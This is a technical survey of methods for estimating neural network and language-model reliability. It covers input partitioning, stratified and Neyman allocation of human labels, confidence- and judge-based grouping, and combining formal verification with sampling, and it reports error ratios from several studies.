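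Verification can also replace sampling within a cell. If a verifier proves only part of a cell, the assessor can conservatively set the cell's failure rate to the unproved proportion. For example, if the verifier has proved a tenth of the cell, the failure rate could be as high as 0.9. Both papers mistakenly give the proved proportion as the conservative figure.

### Changes to the partition and the estimator since 2025

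Recent verification methods have replaced equal cells with boxes whose sizes adapt to the network. Li and colleagues repeatedly split the most probable box that they have not yet proved entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so boxes can stay large where the network's behaviour does not change. They calculate each box's weight exactly from an assumed normal distribution of inputs. They define safety as a condition on the network's output, so the boxes need no labels. This method avoids two of the 2021 model's difficulties, but only when engineers know the input distribution and can write the requirement as a formula.

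Li and colleagues tested nine networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs. Dividing each input's range into 250 parts would give about a trillion cells. Their method took between 47 and 386 seconds per network and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. For one network, the probability of a safe output was between 0.985 and 1. That range is much wider than the 2021 model's confidence bounds, but it does not depend on sampling or on guessed labels. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, up to 65% of the probability remained undecided. Li and colleagues say the growth in the number of boxes as inputs are added is still a problem for the method.

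*BaB-prob* (2025) picks a unit inside the network and separates the inputs that make the unit's value negative from those that do not. It then calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of each group, and stops splitting when the totals show whether the network meets the required probability.

Reliability models for language models still use the weighted sum, but not geometric cells. In the hierarchical model by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Zhao and colleagues, the subdomains are types of task, such as coding in Python and coding in C++. The model replaces the independence assumption with a hierarchy, in which results on one type of task affect the estimates for related types. It also replaces the normal approximation with Bayesian estimates from a set of priors, and reports their range.

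*More Agents, More Reliable?* shows the effect on a subdomain without observed failures. Three language models extracted hazard codes from web pages about chemicals. None failed on chemicals with a single code, in 18 to 20 runs per model. The upper ends of their estimated failure rates for these chemicals were still 0.076, 0.115 and 0.137, and were higher for the models that failed more often on chemicals with several codes. The 2021 formula would have given all three models an estimate of zero, with zero variance.

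The same paper describes how to express uncertainty about the weights. If m of M logged requests fall in a subdomain, its weight lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s measures the strength of the prior. This works well with a few task types but badly with thousands of cells. With s = 1 and 1,000 logged inputs, the weight of a cell containing none of those inputs could be anything from zero to about 0.001, which is 62 times the average weight when there are 62,500 cells.

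The paper also differs from the 2021 model in its oracle, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the European Chemicals Agency's record, even when all the models agree on another answer. The researchers tested each model ten times on each of the nine chemicals, but these repeated runs are no more independent than many tests in one cell. Scoring each chemical once instead raised the upper end of the best model's overall failure rate from 0.036 to 0.335.

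Zhao's November 2026 article, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, keeps the idea of testing around each input. For a language model, the neighbourhood of a request consists of other wordings that leave the task unchanged. Zhao writes that an assessor has to model problems such as errors in judging the answers and dependence between observations, and warns that 2,000 dependent observations may carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

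## Which ways of grouping a neural network's inputs make reliability estimates cheaper?

Grouping inputs by how likely the network is to get them wrong works best. In experiments, it has reduced the number of human labels needed by between 0% and about 90%. Assessors usually estimate this likelihood from the network's own confidence or a second model's evaluation of its answers. Both can be misleading, and an assessor who relies on them to test very few inputs from some groups can get a worse estimate than random sampling would give.

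These experiments start from a large pool of unlabelled inputs collected in use. Running the network on the whole pool and sorting the inputs into groups costs little, so the assessor can find each group's weight by counting its inputs. Labelling is the main cost. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical scans, where finding the true label may take a biopsy.

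Partitioning is better suited to neural networks than to reliable software, because a network may fail often on some groups of inputs. For example, a network with 90% accuracy may fail on half of the inputs where its confidence is lowest.

The results below are error ratios, each a method's mean squared error divided by that of random sampling with the same number of labels. A ratio of 0.5 means the method needs about half as many labels for the same precision.

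### Confidence and internal activations

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Li, Cao and colleagues put the most confident 80% of the pool in one group, the next 10% in a second and the least confident 10% in a third. They gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. With 35 to 180 labels, the average error ratios on three small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST were 0.38, 0.37 and 0.20.

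The lowest ratio came from a network with 98.7% accuracy. If all its failures lay in the least confident tenth of the pool, 13% of that group would fail, and the variance formula would give a ratio of 0.22. Sampling the same groups in proportion to their size would give 0.88, so most of the reduction comes from sampling the low-confidence groups more heavily.

Li, Cao and colleagues then trained networks on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 0 and 8. Accuracy fell below 80%, and the error ratios rose to 3.3, 3.8 and 2.9. These are about what the allocation would produce if confidence carried no information at all. When every group has the same failure rate, the ratio is the sum of each squared weight divided by that group's share of the labels:

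0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

The uneven allocation did the damage. With proportional allocation, the same uninformative groups would have given a ratio of about 1.

Grouping by predicted class could have exposed this fault. Suppose a network swaps 0s and 8s but is otherwise 99% accurate. It fails on nearly everything it calls a 0 or an 8 and on very little else, so proportional allocation across predicted digits would give a ratio of about 0.06. Li, Cao and colleagues report no such experiment, and real networks rarely confuse two classes so completely. But recording the predicted class takes no extra work, and grouping by it can reveal a systematic confusion that grouping by confidence would miss.

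Their preferred method uses the activations (outputs) of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer. Dividing each neuron's range into 20 sections gives too many combinations to sample one by one. Their algorithm instead starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time. At each step it generates 300 random batches and adds the one that makes the sample's activations most like the pool's. Across 20 experiments, which included steering a car and classifying photographs, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. It stayed at or below 0.50 for the networks trained on swapped labels.

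### Distance from the training data

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) later reported less favourable results for the activation method in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, which compared it with their own method, DeepEST. DeepEST looks for failures while estimating accuracy. It can use either confidence or the distance between an input and the training data, or both, and it measures distance by comparing the network's activations on the new input with those on training examples.

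DeepEST selects inputs one at a time. With probability 0.8 it favours inputs that the network seems likely to get wrong, and otherwise it picks one at random. It then reweights the results to correct for the uneven selection. Guerriero and colleagues selected 200 images to label from pools of 10,000 and repeated each experiment 30 times. The table shows their results converted to error ratios.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Activation method | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, distance | DeepEST, both |
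|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 0.40 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 0.95 | 1.58 | 4.73 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 1.10 | 7.24 | 4.56 | 1.97 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 1.20 | 3.34 | 4.21 | 1.45 |

With only 30 repetitions, a ratio between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance, so the activation method shows a clear gain on one of the five networks. Combining confidence with distance gives large gains on three networks and none on the other two. On MNIST, the probability of failure rises steeply with distance from the training data, but on the two CIFAR datasets distance hardly separates failures from successes.

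Sampling by confidence alone found the most failures, but its estimation error was higher than random sampling's on all five networks. With 200 labels on ConvNet5, it found 45 of the pool's 95 failing images, while random sampling found two. Its estimates were poor because it seldom selects images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, and each one it does select has a large effect on the estimate after reweighting.

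In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) used a clustering algorithm to partition inputs into ten non-overlapping groups, each containing inputs with similar confidence or similar distance. They allocated labels among the groups using Neyman's formula, substituting the spread of confidence or distance in each group for the unknown spread of failures. They tested nine image classifiers and two steering networks with 50 to 800 labels.

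This method was among the three most precise of eight in 22 of 24 comparisons. Random sampling was among the top three in only 12, but most direct tests showed no statistically significant difference between the two. The method's clearer benefit was that it found more failures. With 200 labels on MNIST, grouping by confidence found 38 on average, compared with 15 for random sampling, with no evident loss of precision. The additional failures are useful to a developer who plans to retrain the network on its mistakes.

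### Using a second model's opinion

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under proportional allocation, the best groups in principle contain inputs on which the network has a similar probability of being right. Two images that look alike can differ greatly in that probability.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a general-purpose image classifier, on many tasks, dividing the inputs into ten groups. Groups based on the model's confidence were generally better than groups of similar-looking images. Groups based on how much probability a larger, more accurate CLIP model gave to the smaller model's answers were better still. The larger model can give a low probability to an answer that the smaller model gives a high probability, and the smaller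 model's confidence alone cannot reveal this.

Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and about five times as efficient on photographs of cars. On a set of frames from a simulated environment, it was no more efficient than random sampling, because the predictions barely distinguished the images that CLIP got right from those it got wrong.

Neyman allocation based on raw confidence sometimes did worse than random sampling. On one dataset it assigned too few labels to the most confident group, where the results still varied considerably. Calibration, which adjusts confidence to match how often the network is right, removed the problem. But Fogliato and colleagues calibrated on a labelled half of each dataset, which an assessor limited to 100 labels would not have. They recommend proportional allocation as the default.

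### Groups for evaluating language models

Language models make confidence harder to measure, because one correct answer can take many wordings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, ask a smaller model each question ten times and measure how much its answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. Each group's share of the labels is proportional to

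size × (√(s(1 − s)) + 0.75),

where s is the average fraction of the ten answers that match the most common one.

To match the precision of random sampling, the method needed 144 labels instead of 200 on a test of academic knowledge, 266 instead of 340 on a harder version, and 68 instead of 80 on questions about images. It needed 22 instead of 30 on graduate-level science questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On average, it needed 23% fewer labels.

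In a separate comparison on the academic test, proportional allocation to the same groups had an average error ratio of 0.91, the new rule had 0.84, and Neyman's allocation with the true spreads had 0.83. Small differences may be noise, since replacing the constant 0.75 with 5 makes the new rule almost proportional, yet its ratio was 0.88 rather than 0.91.

The constant also limits how much the variance can rise, however misleading the smaller model is. The square root is at most 0.5, so the factor in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, every group therefore gets at least 60% of its proportional share, and the variance is at most 1.67 times that of proportional allocation.

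*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) selects individual inputs and reweights them, as DeepEST does. Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted this approach to longer written answers in two ways, and neither beat random sampling. Their explanation is that the smaller model's predictions were often confident on questions where the larger model's were not, and the reweighting magnified those mismatches.

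Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated the effect of grouping from the effect of allocation. People had judged whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers, and an automatic judge's scores for the same answers defined ten groups. The researchers used 250 of the 1,000 human labels for each system. For the system RTR-2, grouping with proportional allocation gave an error ratio of 0.36, and using the judge's scores to set the allocation lowered it to 0.18. For RTR + rerank, the same two methods gave ratios of 0.68 and 1.02, so score-guided allocation eliminated the gain from grouping.

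Score-guided allocation reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, compared with proportional allocation to the same groups. The change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave one group of answers scores close to 1, although people rejected 23% of those answers. Score-guided allocation cut that group's labels from 25 to five, which raised the group's contribution to the variance more than sixfold. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 settings.

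In eight further comparisons, which used people's preferences between pairs of responses, proportional allocation across score groups gave ratios between 0.62 and 0.93. The largest gains came from a dataset whose baseline already sampled separately from four types of task, so the judge's scores added information that the task types lacked. Shuffling the scores at random removed the gain.

An allocation learned from a pilot gave less precise estimates than the score-guided one for all 19 systems when the pilot used at least a fifth of the labels. Averaging the two allocations gave more precise estimates than score guidance alone for 17 systems, but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because reusing pilot results introduces bias.

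A more precise estimate for each system does not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, score-guided allocation picked the best of the 19 systems 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. With 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%.

Sampling groups at different rates may not reduce the number of human reviews by much, even when an LLM judge is much better on one group than another. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), if a judge accounts for 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, this approach reduces the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%.

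### Confident mistakes and changes in use

Confident mistakes are especially harmful because they fall in trusted groups, which may get few labels. Suppose a trusted group makes up half of the inputs in use and the network fails on 5% of it, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The assessor gives the group two of 200 labels. About 90% of the time both inputs pass, and the overall estimate is 2.5 points too low on average. Otherwise there is usually one failure, which adds 25 points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, but an assessor who runs the test once will probably see no failures in this group.

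Giving every group at least half of its proportional share of the test inputs limits how much precision a poor allocation can lose. Basing the groups on information from outside the network, such as a second model's answers, also helps, because a network's confidence comes from the same training that produced its mistakes.

A change in use alters the groups' weights, as it did when a second firm bought the payroll program. The assessor can correct the weights without new labels by counting how many inputs from a fresh pool fall into each group.

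Fresh weights are not enough if the network also starts to fail on inputs it is confident about, and only new labels can reveal those failures. Fogliato and colleagues warn that predictions of correctness may be poor on data unlike the training set, and that Neyman allocation may then be much less precise than proportional allocation.

Groups based on operating conditions, such as weather, are easier to reuse in a new place. None of the experiments above tested such groups, but the variance formulas give an idea of how much they could reduce the variance. If it rains during 20% of driving, and a network fails on 10% of images in rain and 2% otherwise, proportional allocation reduces the variance by only 3%, and Neyman's allocation reduces it by 15%. Grouping by confidence will often separate failures better, but weather records can supply the weights for a city where the car has never driven,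 provided that the failure rates in rain and in dry weather are the same there.

### A few groups or thousands of cells?

Small geometric cells are a poor way to group inputs when only a few hundred human labels are available. A stratified estimate needs at least one label in every group, but in the two-dimensional model of Zhao and colleagues, 200 labels would leave more than 99% of the 62,500 cells without one. Having so many cells also brings little benefit, because most cells far from any change of label probably have failure rates close to zero or, if the network is wrong throughout the cell, close to one, and merging cells with equal failure rates loses nothing.

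The language-model experiments show that using too many groups can increase error even on a much smaller scale. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the average error ratio was 0.84 with five groups and 0.86 with eight, though the difference may be due to chance. In one of the preference comparisons by Liu, Zou and colleagues, 100 labels were spread across 40 groups, and 30 of those groups received only two labels each. Halving the number of groups reduced the error.

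Cells are better than low-confidence groups for work that a machine can do without human labels. Because a cell has fixed boundaries, a program can generate thousands of inputs inside it, and a verifier can try to prove that the network's label is constant throughout it. A map of cells can also show where the network's answers are unstable. A low-confidence group has no simple shape. Its members may be scattered across the input space, and retraining the network may move many of them to another group.

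### Combining verified cells with suspicious groups

An assessor can use cells for the part of the input space that a verifier can handle and suspicion-based groups for the rest. They first verify as many frequently used cells as is worthwhile and establish the correct label for each. They then set aside the pool inputs that fall in those cells, sort the remaining inputs by suspicion, and label a sample from each group. With v as the verified share of use and μ as the fraction of it that has wrong labels, the earlier formula for the failure rate becomes

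θ = vμ + Σ p_gθ_g,

where the sum covers the unverified groups, whose weights p_g add up to 1 − v.

Suppose verified cells cover 90% of use and their labels are all correct. Another 8% of use looks safe and fails 1% of the time, and the last 2% looks suspicious and fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.48%. The table gives the number of sampled labels needed for a standard error of one tenth of that rate. It leaves out the work of establishing the verified cells' labels.

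| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling from the whole pool | 20,700 |
| Verification, then random sampling from the rest | 2,000 |
| Three groups without verification, with 10% of labels in the trusted group | 1,200 |
| Verification, then Neyman's allocation between the other two groups | 1,100 |

Grouping without verification does almost as well as the combined method here, but only because the network happens never to fail on the trusted 90% of inputs. The assessor cannot know this from about 120 passing tests, since the 95% upper bound on that group's failure rate would still be about 2.4%. That could add 2.2 percentage points to an estimated total failure rate of 0.48%. Verification can remove this uncertainty if the verified cells' labels are right.

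If the labels are wrong for even 0.1% of verified use, the failure rate rises by 0.09 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total. The network's own confidence doesn't help find these labels, but a second model could. The assessor could ask a person to check the verified cells where the two models disagree and a random sample of the others. Checking the disagreements may uncover wrong labels quickly, but the assessor still needs the random sample to estimate how many remain.
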